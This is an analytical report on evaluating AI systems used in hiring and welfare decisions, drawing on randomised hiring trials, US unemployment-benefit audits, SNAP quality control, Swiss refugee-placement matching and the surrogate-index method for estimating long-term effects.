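Aka and colleagues also tested the report on past applicants to junior jobs. Adding the AI's ratings to a prediction model raised how often it ranked someone who passed the final interview above someone who failed, from 62% to 79%. Guessing would get 50%. The model was still predicting a hiring manager's opinion, though, and the researchers can't rule out that some recruiters had told managers what the AI's report said. If they had, the ratings would predict managers' decisions partly because the report had influenced them.

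### Offers, starts and the first month

An outcome that the interviewer doesn't control is a better test. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, followed applicants as far as their first month of work. Their partner was PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study.)

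The company received 70,884 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that the researchers randomised 67,056 eligible applications, assigning 53,660 to either a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. The review also reports that 78% of the remaining applicants, who could choose between the two, chose the AI.

The AI asked questions from the same guide that the human interviewers used, but it never decided whom to hire. A human recruiter reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's score on a test of language and analytical skills. The trial therefore measures what changes when an AI conducts the interview, but it doesn't test the use of AI to select people.

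In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. These figures include everyone assigned to the AI, even the 5% who ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine and the 7% who ran into technical faults. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had expected the AI's interviews to be worse.

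The number of offers is weak evidence by itself. In the human group, recruiters judged interviews they had conducted themselves, whereas in the AI group they judged interviews conducted by the AI. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores, mainly because they rated fewer people low and more people medium. The AI may have drawn out better information, or recruiters may have scored its interviews more generously.

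The later outcomes help decide between these explanations. For every 100 people who started work from the human group, about 118 started from an AI group of the same size. The AI group also had 17% more people still employed after a month, so the extra recruits seem to have stayed about as often as everyone else. If the 18 extra people had come from generous marking and had stayed only half as often as the others, the increase after a month would have been 9%.

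Starts and one-month retention rose by almost the same proportion, which suggests that the two groups left at similar rates once they had started. The rise in retention therefore isn't evidence that the AI found people who stay longer. Chicago Booth's summary reports that, among people who had started work, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to stay. But Jabarian and Henkel's 6% is for people who had accepted an offer, including some who never started. The AI benefited the company mostly by filling more jobs from the same number of applicants.

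Staying a month in the job is also an ambiguous sign of quality. An excellent recruit may leave after three weeks for better pay, and a poor one may stay for lack of an alternative. A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) goes beyond retention and reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. This is reassuring about the extra recruits, but how much depends on how small a decline the study could have detected.

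### What happened to the applicants a year later

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, waited longer and looked at the applicants' later careers. In April 2024 they began advertising for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 3,296 people applied. The researchers randomly assigned 2,535 applicants to a recorded interview, in which they answered set questions on video or audio without a live interviewer. They assigned another 94 to a live Zoom interview and 667 to a control group who only had to confirm that they were still interested.

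In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% of those asked for a live interview and 40% of those asked for a recorded one. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Well-qualified applicants also dropped out. Among those with a college degree, 87% of the control group continued, compared with 41% of those asked for a recorded interview.

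The researchers told some applicants that an AI would assess them and others that people would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower among those told it would be an AI, a difference small enough to be chance. Applicants seem to have objected mainly to the recorded format.

An AI tool and professional recruiters both scored the completed interviews, regardless of what the applicants had been told. The tool, a commercial product, read only the transcripts. About a year after the applications, the researchers found around 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn and recorded whether each person had changed job or role, whether those out of work had found a job, and how senior they were. The AI's scores generally predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores or measures taken from CVs.

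This comparison was not itself randomised, because the same interviews received both kinds of score. It has a clear advantage over records of job performance because it includes people the employer did not hire. But these outcomes are very different from how well someone would have done the advertised job.

Aka and colleagues' data give reason to doubt that a new job on LinkedIn measures ability. Five months after their second experiment, 23% of the people who had passed the AI interview reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who completed it and failed and 16% of those who never completed it. Willingness to finish the interview seems to have mattered more than the result, probably because people who finish are looking harder for work.

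The AI's predictions could also be partly self-fulfilling. More than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the interview platform in Avery and colleagues' study. If some applicants later found work through employers that used the same tool, a high score would predict a new job because similar scores had helped decide who got one. Errors shared across employers would then look like accurate predictions. If several employers wrongly rejected an applicant with a low score, her failure to find a job would seem to confirm the score.

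The AI did better than people even though its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews scored by human experts. Avery and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer influenced how they scored the rest. A model that learns from many people's ratings may average out these inconsistencies. However, it would keep any bias that most of the raters shared, and this study did not measure job performance, which could have exposed such a bias.

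### Jobs and interviews by lottery

Older experiments come closer to measuring what employers lose by rejecting applicants. Their technology is outdated, so they are poor evidence of how well today's AI performs, but they show what an employer can learn by accepting applicants it would normally reject.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, studied an online marketplace where workers without a record struggled to get their first job. She hired 952 randomly chosen applicants for data-entry work, then posted public evaluations of them, some brief and some detailed. The people she hired were more successful at finding later work than the applicants she had randomly rejected, and those with detailed evaluations were more successful than those with brief ones.

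The second comparison isolates the value of information, because both groups had done the same kind of job for the same employer and differed only in how much other employers could learn about them. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the cost of the experiment. But much of that benefit went to the workers and to later employers, which helps explain why a single firm may be unwilling to hire someone untried.

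*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in hiring for white-collar jobs. An algorithm selected promising CVs, and the experiment randomly assigned those applicants either to get an interview automatically or to need a human screener's approval first. Candidates chosen by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer, 18% more likely to accept one, and more productive once they started work. Aka and colleagues note that the algorithm gave more interviews to candidates with unconventional backgrounds.

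Cowgill's productivity result matters most here, because a candidate can't raise her measured output by pleasing an interviewer. If the algorithm had only learned what interviewers like, the candidates it chose would have received more offers without doing better work. The experiment provided less evidence about the algorithm's rejections, because the lottery included only applicants it had approved.

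As of October 2026, no randomised trial of a current AI hiring tool appears to have followed recruits for a year or more. Avery and colleagues followed up after a year, but on careers in general rather than performance in the job. Aka and colleagues, who had no data on performance or retention, call for long-term studies of how recruits do at work.

### People whom every process refuses

A trial comparing two hiring processes can show which gives better results overall, but not how many people each wrongly turns away. Even a clear improvement may hide a large change in who gets hired.

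Jabarian and Henkel's figures illustrate this. Write *a* for the share of applicants who would get an offer only if the AI interviewed them, and *h* for the share who would get one only from a human interview. The difference in offer rates is

*a* − *h* = 9.73% − 8.70% = 1.03%.

The AI may have helped 1.03% of applicants and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 6.03% and prevented another 5% from getting an offer they would otherwise have received. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because the totals are the same in both and each applicant has only one first interview. If most of the 5% had something in common, such as an accent that the AI misheard, the overall result could look excellent even though the tool treated that group badly. Researchers who suspect that the tool harms a particular group could compare that group's offer rates under the two processes, if enough of its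 members applied.

Even that comparison fails when both processes make the same mistake. Between 82% and 90% of the applicants would have got no offer whoever interviewed them, depending on how far the two sets of offers overlap. If the recruiters, who make the final decision in both groups, undervalue people who have been out of work for a long time, they will reject these people in both groups and the trial will show no difference.

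The trial would need to hire some rejected applicants at random within each group. Of the 53,660 people assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer, about 48,700 received no offer. A lottery that picked 2% of them would have given jobs to about 970 people. If a suspect trait split those recruits in half, that would be more than enough to distinguish a 20% success rate in one half from a 30% rate in the other.

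## What have random checks found in welfare and public services?

A welfare agency can find out whether its refusals are correct by taking a random sample of past decisions and having investigators work each one out again. It doesn't need to award benefits by lottery, because investigators can still establish afterwards whether a claimant met the rules. American states have done this with unemployment insurance for decades. The method predates today's AI systems, but it works the same way whether a person or a machine made the decision.

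### How states audit unemployment claims

The Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) programme covers every US state. Each week, a state draws separate random samples of the payments it made and the claims it refused. A trained investigator then reconstructs each case, using the file and new information from the claimant, the employer and others. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, the investigator also records the cause of any error and who was responsible for it.

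The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the current sample sizes. The ten smallest states must audit at least 360 payments a year, and the others at least 480. Every state must also audit 150 refusals of each of three types:

- monetary, where the agency decided that the worker had not earned enough or worked enough hours before losing the job;
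- separation, where it objected to how the job ended, for example because the worker resigned without good cause;
- nonseparation, which covers everything else, such as not looking for work or turning down a suitable job.

In the 2024 reporting year, states completed about 23,100 audits of payments and about the same number of audits of refusals.

Analysts weight each audited case by the number of claims it represents, because the number of claims changes from week to week. An employer would weight the results of a hiring lottery in the same way.

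A single state's figures are rough. If 12% of its monetary refusals were wrong, a sample of 150 would typically give an estimate between 7% and 17%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to show whether a small rule change reduced errors.

### What an audit of payments leaves out

The best-known BAM figures cover only claims that states paid. In the year to June 2025, overpayments equaled 12.65% of benefits paid and underpayments equaled 0.50%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. The overpayment rate reached 21.07% in 2022, while the underpayment rate has stayed below 1% every year since 2004.

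A sample of unemployment payments leaves out people whom the state wrongly refused, because they received no payment. Such a sample therefore can't show that American states hardly ever give unemployed people too little.

An audit that checks only payments can make a harmful system look like an improvement. If 10,000 people claim the same benefit and 9,000 are entitled to it, an agency that pays everyone gives 10% of the money to people who should not have it. If the agency then introduces an AI system that refuses 3,000 claims, 800 of them correctly, it pays 7,000 people, of whom 200 are not entitled. Auditors who checked only payments would see the overpayment rate fall to about 3%, but they would miss the 2,200 entitled people who were refused. Auditors who checked the refusals would find that 73% were wrong.

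BAM's data on payments begin in January 1988, but its regular audits of refusals began only in August 2001.

*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, cites a 1998 pilot study of losses that the audits had been missing. The study estimated that wrongful refusals may have cost workers over 3% of all regular state benefits. At 2025 spending levels, 3% would be about $1.1 billion, roughly six times the official figure for underpayments. Because the estimate is nearly thirty years old, the dollar figure indicates only the possible scale. The audits of refusals do not put a dollar value on lost benefits.

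### How many refusals are wrong?

O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals were wrong over the past ten years. For monetary refusals, the national error rate was 17.68% in 2020, 8.54% in 2022 and 11.26% in 2023.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the overpayment rate, which is a share of money rather than of decisions. The overpayment rate also leaves out some errors that state rules treat as technically proper, such as those the state discovered too late to correct. The rate for refusals includes errors of that kind.

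The samples can also help locate a fault. States normally decide whether someone earned enough by counting wages from a "base period", the first four of the last five completed quarters. For a worker who claims in May 2026, that is the calendar year 2025. If she started work in September 2025, her wages from 2026 don't count. Many states therefore have to check an alternative base period as well, usually the last four completed quarters, which for her would be April 2025 to March 2026.

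California and Georgia have this rule, and wrongful monetary refusals were far more common in both states in 2023 than in the country as a whole. O'Rourke groups the refusals by whether the agency had recalculated the worker's earnings (a redetermination) and, if so, whether it had used an alternative or extended base period. The last column below combines her figures to show where the wrongful refusals came from.

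| Place and overall rate of wrongful refusal | What the agency had done | Share of monetary refusals | Share of these that were wrong | Share of all wrongful monetary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 11.26% | No recalculation | 67.5% | 6.2% | 37% |
| | Recalculation without another base period | 7.2% | 56.1% | 36% |
| | Recalculation with another base period | 25.1% | 12.0% | 27% |
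| California, 25.58% | No recalculation | 72.2% | 1.7% | 5% |
| | Recalculation without another base period | 19.0% | 90.4% | 67% |
| | Recalculation with another base period | 8.9% | 81.0% | 28% |
| Georgia, 34.81% | No recalculation | 89.4% | 29.9% | 77% |
| | Recalculation without another base period | 9.3% | 83.6% | 22% |
| | Recalculation with another base period | 0.9% | 33.6% | 1% |

Almost all the wrongful refusals in California were in cases where the agency had recalculated the worker's earnings, while more than three quarters of those in Georgia were in cases where it had not. An official who wanted to reduce wrongful refusals would have to start with a different type of case in each state.

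Georgia's main problem seems to be its wage data. Incorrect base-period wages accounted for 98% of the errors in its monetary refusals. Even among paid claims, the recorded wages were right only half the time. In nearly a third, they were too low, by an average of $6,022.

In California, investigators found an error in 97% of monetary refusals, but most of those refusals were still correct. Nearly three quarters of the errors involved the wrong procedure for the alternative base period, and the worker would not have qualified anyway. The 97% figure therefore greatly exaggerates how many people lost money, but a count of wrong results alone would have missed most of these procedural errors.

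The table doesn't prove that recalculating earnings causes mistakes. O'Rourke suggests that agencies recalculate more often in difficult cases, such as when an employer has treated a worker as an independent contractor and so reported no wages for her. The basic rate also includes refusals that the agency corrected before the investigation, and recalculating earnings is one way an agency might discover its mistake. Some figures are also based on very few cases. California's 90.4% comes from 27 audits, and Georgia's 33.6% comes from only two.

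### Food stamps and the second review

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food stamps, has its own quality-control system. FOX 5 NY's *USDA*, a news report on the latest figures, says states review about 50,000 household files a year and the US Department of Agriculture then rechecks about half of them. States have to correct any errors they find in the amount a household received.

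USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, slightly lower than the year before but above Congress's 6% threshold. The department described the errors as waste, but the quality-control system counts underpayments as well as overpayments, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a state was too generous.

The second review guards against a conflict of interest. A state that faces consequences for a high error rate has a reason to find few errors, and its own reviewers may decide doubtful cases in its favor. An agency that audits its own AI system would have a similar conflict. It could ask an outside reviewer to repeat a random share of the audits, then compare the two sets of verdicts.

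### Why checking only suspicious claims misleads

Investigations take time, so agencies prefer to investigate claims that look wrong. If an AI system chooses those claims, the results can seem to confirm the system's assumptions.

A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 10,000 are self-employed. In each group, 5% of claims are wrong, which means 500 from self-employed people and 4,500 from everyone else. The AI flags 2,000 claims from the self-employed and 1,000 from the others. Investigators find that 20% of the flagged claims in each group are wrong.

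The agency now has a list of 600 wrong claims, 400 of them from self-employed people. If it trains the next version of the system on this list and treats every other claim as correct, 4% of self-employed people will appear to make wrong claims, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. The new version would then tend to flag even more self-employed people, although they are no more likely than anyone else to make a wrong claim.

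The agency has investigated about 17% of the self-employed people with correct claims, but only about 1% of the other claimants with correct claims. It has also missed 4,300 of the 4,500 wrong claims from people who are not self-employed. Comparing the success rates of the investigations wouldn't reveal these problems, because 20% of the flagged claims were wrong in each group.

A random sample of 2,000 claims would give a more accurate comparison. It would include about 200 claims from self-employed people, of which perhaps 10 would be wrong, and 1,800 from others, of which about 90 would be wrong, a rate of 5% in both groups. Chance could move the rate for self-employed people to 2% or 8%, but it is very unlikely to produce the much larger difference in the agency's records. The agency can keep using the AI to choose most of its investigations if it reserves some for a random sample and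 analyses those results separately.

### What these samples could reveal about an AI

States have reason to automate their decisions because many first payments are late. In the 2023 fiscal year, states made 69.1% of first payments on ordinary in-state claims within the deadline of 14 or 21 days, below the acceptable level of 87%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025). A faster system might make more mistakes, but an existing audit could detect them with little extra effort if the state recorded which decisions an AI had made.

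If an AI made half of a state's separation refusals and staff made the rest, a year's audit would include about 75 of each. Even if the AI were wrong twice as often as staff, in 24% of refusals rather than 12%, the state would need about 157 audits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take a little over two years.

The states together audit about 7,700 refusals of each type a year. If they used the same AI for half of their decisions, they would have about 3,850 audits in each group. About 2,000 in each group would be enough to distinguish a 12% error rate from a 15% one, though the weights would raise that number somewhat. National data are therefore much better than one state's for finding a shared error.

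Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of refusals, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no example of it is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one refusal in a hundred, a state's sample of 150 has a 22% chance of containing no cases of it. If it affects one in a thousand, that chance is 86%. A national sample of 7,700 would probably contain about seven or eight cases of the rarer fault, but investigators in different states might each record one as an isolated mistake. Someone would have to compare the cases to see that they had the same cause.

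A higher error rate for the AI wouldn't prove that it was worse than the staff, because it may have had harder cases. O'Rourke makes the same point about recalculated earnings. The AI is at least as likely to have had easier cases, since an agency will probably give it the simple claims first. To compare them fairly, the agency would have to assign claims at random to the AI or its staff.

### When caseworkers ignore the advice

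In many public services, an AI only advises the caseworker who makes the decision, so an audit of the final decisions would measure the AI and the caseworker together. An agency can find out what the advice adds by giving it to some caseworkers and not to others.

Behncke, Frölich and Lechner reported a trial with Swiss caseworkers in 2009. A computer program estimated how much each employment scheme would help a particular jobseeker and suggested the best one. The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers had access to the suggestions. According to Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions.

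The trial therefore provided evidence about what happens when an agency offers caseworkers such a tool, but very little about whether the tool's suggestions were good. If the program recommends a wage subsidy and the caseworker still sends the person to a computer course, nobody learns what the subsidy would have done for that person.

A larger trial is rarely a practical solution. Suppose that half of jobseekers normally find work, and that following the program's suggestion would raise this to 60% in cases where the caseworker would have chosen something else. If caseworkers always followed it, researchers would need about 380 such cases in each group to detect the effect. If they followed it only 5% of the time, the average effect would shrink from 10 percentage points to half a point, and researchers would need about 157,000 cases in each group. If caseworkers follow a fraction *c* of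 the suggestions, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/*c*².

Researchers can estimate the effect of following the advice by dividing the average effect by *c*. In this example, they would divide half a point by 0.05 to get back to 10 points. This assumes that a suggestion makes no difference unless the caseworker follows it. The division also multiplies the margin of error by 20, and the result applies only to the kinds of cases in which caseworkers were willing to take the advice. If they accepted the safe suggestions and rejected the unusual ones, the unusual ones would remain untested.

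If the advice is bad, the harm might begin only after the trial, when new staff with less experience or heavier workloads accept recommendations that their predecessors ignored.

The caseworkers' refusal does not prove that the advice was poor. Raji and Liu note that their model of lost trust applies only if people see the results of one decision before making the next. A caseworker may advise many other jobseekers in the months before she learns whether the first found work. She might instead ignore the program because she disagrees with its aims, a problem that Liu and colleagues describe as common in reforms that work through such tools.

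Finding no effect may also mean that the agency's existing methods are already fairly good. Agencies without a predictive model still use rules to choose people. Liu and colleagues cite research by Johnson and Zhang on housing vouchers, where agencies rank applicants by categories such as health needs and ties to the area. A trial compares the model with rules like these, so even a reasonably accurate model might not improve on them.

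Results can be better when a service tests advice together with the help meant to follow it. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven student advising system raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. But they report that an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. The two settings are too different to compare directly, and the Georgia State trial doesn't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the extra advising.

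At a minimum, an agency that runs a trial should record each recommendation alongside what the caseworker did. If the two differ in most cases, the agency will know that it hasn't yet tested the algorithm. Where the caseworker's scheme and the algorithm's are both suitable, it could then choose between them by lottery and compare how many people find work under each.

### What investigators can miss

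BAM investigators judge each case by the state's law and its official written policies. If a policy is unreasonable, or the agency misread the law when writing it, an investigator who applies it faithfully will mark the refusal as correct. An AI system that follows the same policy would then score highly against the investigators' verdicts while repeating the agency's mistake.

Investigators may also rely on the same incomplete records as the original decision-maker. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that in 2024, investigators did not interview the claimant in 56% of audits of monetary refusals, 50% of audits of separation refusals and 19% of audits of payments. If an employer reported none of a claimant's wages and nobody asks her about them, both the agency and the investigator may conclude that she earned nothing.

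Investigators reviewing a refusal look only at the type of issue that led to it. If a state refuses a worker because she resigned, the investigator examines the resignation but not whether she had earned enough to qualify. The official rate of wrongful refusals can therefore include people who were ineligible for another reason.

Other people never enter the sample. BAM removes refused claims that the claimant withdrew, and someone who abandons a confusing online form leaves no refusal to audit. If an agency replaced its form with an AI assistant that discouraged people from finishing their claims, its measured error rates might stay the same or even fall.

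An agency could reduce some of these problems by requiring an interview in every audited case and by hiding the original verdict from the investigator until she has reached her own. It should be especially careful if investigators also use AI. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so an investigator who relies on one model to check another may confirm its errors.

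Even a perfect investigator could establish only whether the claimant was entitled to the benefit, not whether it helped her. O'Rourke points out that a wrongful refusal can cause hardship even if the worker wins her appeal, because she needs money for rent and food while she waits. BAM doesn't record claimants' later benefit history, so its data can't show whether the people it sampled went on to need more help.

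## How can outcomes that take years be tracked or estimated sooner?

An organisation has to follow people long after a decision to learn whether a lost benefit pushed someone into debt, or whether a recruit was still doing well after two years. Much of this follow-up depends on what the organisation stores when it makes the decision, because it usually can't reconstruct the details later.

### What to keep from each decision

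The record of a decision should include the information the AI received, the score or recommendation it gave, the model version, and what the organisation then did. The organisation has to copy the information at the time, because files change. If a claimant's file listed one child when the AI assessed her and lists two now, nobody can use the current file to explain the score. The version matters because a vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. An organisation that uses a language model should also keep the written instructions it gave the model, since different wording can produce a different verdict. If a lottery played any part in the decision, the record should include each person's odds.

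The organisation then needs a way to link each person to later results, such as an identity number that appears in payroll, benefit or health records. Researchers can use it to look up people who don't answer surveys. The clerks who compile these records usually don't know what the AI recommended, so they have no reason to favour it. But a payroll database shows only whether someone has a job and what it pays, so an employer that wants to know how well that person does the job must collect that information itself.

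Finally, there has to be a comparison group, tracked in the same way, to show what would have happened without the AI.

### Three years of refugee placements

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) followed about 2,000 refugee cases, each a single person or a family, for three years. The Swiss migration agency places refugees in one of 26 cantons. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly assigned each eligible case to one of two groups. In one group, an algorithm called GeoMatch recommended cantons to maximize total employment. In the other, the system recommended a randomly chosen canton. Placement officers made the final decision without knowing which procedure had produced the recommendation.

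The groups had separate but identical sets of places, so they did not compete for places and the algorithm could not do well simply by sending more people to the cantons with the most jobs. The officers followed about 97% of the recommendations, whereas the Swiss caseworkers in the 2009 trial had largely ignored theirs.

The researchers measured employment with an asylum register that includes job histories reported by employers. Over three years, refugees in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months, and the algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points. Employment was almost the same in both groups through the first year, then diverged. At 36 months, 47.7% of cases in the comparison group had an adult in work, and the share was 5.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm's group. If the trial had stopped after twelve months, the researchers would probably have concluded that the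 algorithm had no effect.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The 95% range for the main result runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, and when the researchers counted individuals rather than cases, the range included zero. They registered their analysis plan three years into the trial, though before they received the employment data, and the plan did not list employment at 36 months. They also developed the algorithm themselves.

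The results came out more than six years after the first draw, and other agencies did not wait for them. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* page reports that staff at an American resettlement agency began using the tool in 2023 and that the Swiss outcomes were not yet ready to analyse.

### People who disappear and economies that change

In the Swiss trial, 2.5% of adults in the comparison group and 2.3% in the algorithm group had no active record after three years, probably because most had left the country. These losses are too small and too similar to explain the result.

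Larger or uneven losses could easily create a false effect. If half the people in each of two groups of 1,000 find work, but 100 of the unemployed people in one group emigrate and drop out of the records, that group appears to have 500 people in work out of 900, or 56%, rather than 50%. This false gap of 6 points is bigger than the real one at 36 months in Switzerland. An agency should therefore compare how many people each group has lost, and who they were, before it compares the results.

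Circumstances may also change before the outcomes are known. The Swiss trial began weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic closed restaurants and hotels, which were among the main employers of refugees. The researchers could not distinguish the algorithm's effect from zero for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but it was 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023.

Bansak and colleagues think the algorithm did badly at first because it had learned from data on the economy before the pandemic. They looked at refugees placed in cantons that the algorithm ranked in the top half for them. Among these refugees, a higher ranking had little relation to employment in the early years but was associated with better employment later. The researchers had not planned to split the results by period, although they had warned about the pandemic in their plan. The average over the whole trial mixes the two periods,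 so it may not be a good guide to either.

### When the verdict arrives after the model has gone

An AI model may also be replaced before the outcomes of its decisions are known. If an employer replaces its model every six months and judges recruits after 24 months, it will have replaced four versions by the time it can judge the first people version 1 selected. The last people version 1 selected will not reach 24 months until month 30, when version 5 is also due for replacement.

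The Swiss agency had a milder form of this problem. It retrained the algorithm roughly every quarter, producing perhaps fourteen sets of predictions over three and a half years. The researchers kept the kind of model, the personal details it used, and the goal of three-year employment fixed, even when better methods appeared during the trial. The result therefore applies to a way of building the algorithm rather than to any one version. Retraining could not adapt the algorithm to the pandemic in time, because the three-year outcomes of people placed in 2020 were not known until 2023.

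Outcome data that arrives after a model has been replaced can still help in evaluating the new model if the two have something in common. If version 1 undervalued people with career gaps because of the hiring records in its training data, and version 5's training data includes the same records, version 5 may well have the same fault. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which gives some reason to expect this, though they did not compare successive versions of one model.

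The employer can also test the new model directly on the old cases. The lottery admitted 180 people whom version 1 had rejected, and 54 of them did well. If the employer kept their applications, it can run version 5 on them and see whom it would accept. Suppose it would accept 40 of them, and 24 of these did well, compared with 30 of the other 140. The success rates are 60% and 21%, and a random choice of 40 people would have included only about 12 who did well, so version 5 can identify good candidates whom version 1 missed.

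This takes an afternoon rather than two years, but it works only because the lottery gave people jobs regardless of their scores and the employer kept the inputs. The developers must not have trained version 5 on these 180 results, or it might reproduce them from its training data instead of predicting them. The job must also still require the same abilities.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

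An employer may not want to wait for even the first long-term result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating a long-term effect from early results. The method needs a new trial that has recorded only early outcomes, and older records from outside a trial that contain both early and late outcomes.

1. In the old records, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from people's background. This prediction is the surrogate index.
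2. Apply the same model to everyone in the new trial, in both groups, to get a predicted late outcome for each person.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average in the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

For example, a welfare agency wants to know how a training scheme will affect employment after five years, and it has measured employment at three and six months. In its old records, having a job at three months adds 0.2 to the predicted chance of a job after five years, and having one at six months adds 0.5. In the new trial, the scheme raises employment by 4 points at three months and by 10 points at six. The estimated long-term effect is

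0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.8 points.

The method relies on three assumptions. *W* stands for whether a person got the treatment, *S* for the early outcomes, *Y* for the late outcome, *X* for the person's background, and *P* for whether the person is in the new trial or the old records. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

- **Unconfoundedness:** *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*, in the new trial. Among people with the same background, those who got the treatment were no more likely to succeed anyway. A lottery ensures this.
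- **Surrogacy:** *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, in the new trial. Once the early outcomes are known, whether someone got the treatment reveals nothing more about her late outcome. The treatment must have no lasting effect that the early measures miss.
- **Comparability:** *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. People with the same early outcomes and background have the same late outcomes on average, whether they are in the old records or the new trial. This would fail if a recession had made early jobs less secure than before.

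Athey and colleagues show that nobody can test these assumptions with the data available when the method is most useful. Testing surrogacy requires the late outcomes of people in the trial, and agencies use the method because they don't have those outcomes.

### The test on a Californian job programme

Researchers can test the method on an old trial by treating its final results as if they were unknown. Athey and colleagues did this with Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a lottery assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, and records covered the next nine years. The programme raised average employment over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points.

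The researchers set aside the late outcomes from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the old records, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the surrogate index with simply assuming that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) | True nine-year effect (points) |
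|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of an effect that took nine years to measure. The simpler approach gave nearly double the true figure, because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index was similarly accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

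*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed the GAIN data and also found that simple extrapolation misses the long-term effect, even from 32 quarters of data. Its estimates improved when the index covered more quarters and used earnings and welfare payments as well as employment.

Still, someone running the programme at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough. With one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, which was badly wrong. Its standard error was only 0.3, but a standard error does not account for false assumptions. The test was also easier than it looks, because the late outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the first six. Predicting employment in the ninth year alone would have been harder.

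Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions because they had the late outcomes. With one quarter of data, the early outcomes left 5.2 points of the programme's effect unexplained, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, this fell to 0.4 points. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Employment was about 1 point lower among people in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early results and background. This did little damage to the estimate, perhaps because a shift that affects both groups equally cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

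They also calculated the range of effects that would fit the six-quarter data without the assumptions. If surrogacy could fail by any amount, that range would run from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4 points, so almost all the precision comes from assuming that surrogacy holds.

### How an early gain can mislead

The same method can go wrong in hiring. An employer's old records show that 60% of recruits who stay for 30 days also stay for a year. In a trial, the employer lets an AI choose some of its recruits, and 80% of them stay for 30 days, compared with 70% of the others. The method predicts that 48% of the AI's recruits (80% × 60%) will stay for a year, compared with 42% of the others (70% × 60%), a gain of 6 percentage points.

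But the ten extra people in every hundred may not be like the other 70. If only 30% of them stay for the year, they add 3 people to the original 42, so the true figure is 45% and the gain is half what the method predicted. Surrogacy has failed because, among people still employed at 30 days, 56% of the AI's recruits complete the year, compared with 60% of the others.

This is more likely if the employer has trained the AI to maximise 30-day retention. A student who is free until September will almost certainly stay for a month but leave before the year is out. Students may be so rare in the old records that they hardly affect the 60%. Training on 30-day retention doesn't steer the AI away from them, and may even lead it to rank them above settled workers who might get a better offer. As the AI selects more students, the 60% becomes less accurate. If only half of the 80 who pass 30 days stay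 for the year, the final figure is 40%, down from 42% without the AI, but the method would still predict a gain of 6 points.

(Jabarian and Henkel's trial, which followed recruits for a month, ran less of this risk because its AI conducted the interviews and did not choose whom to hire.)

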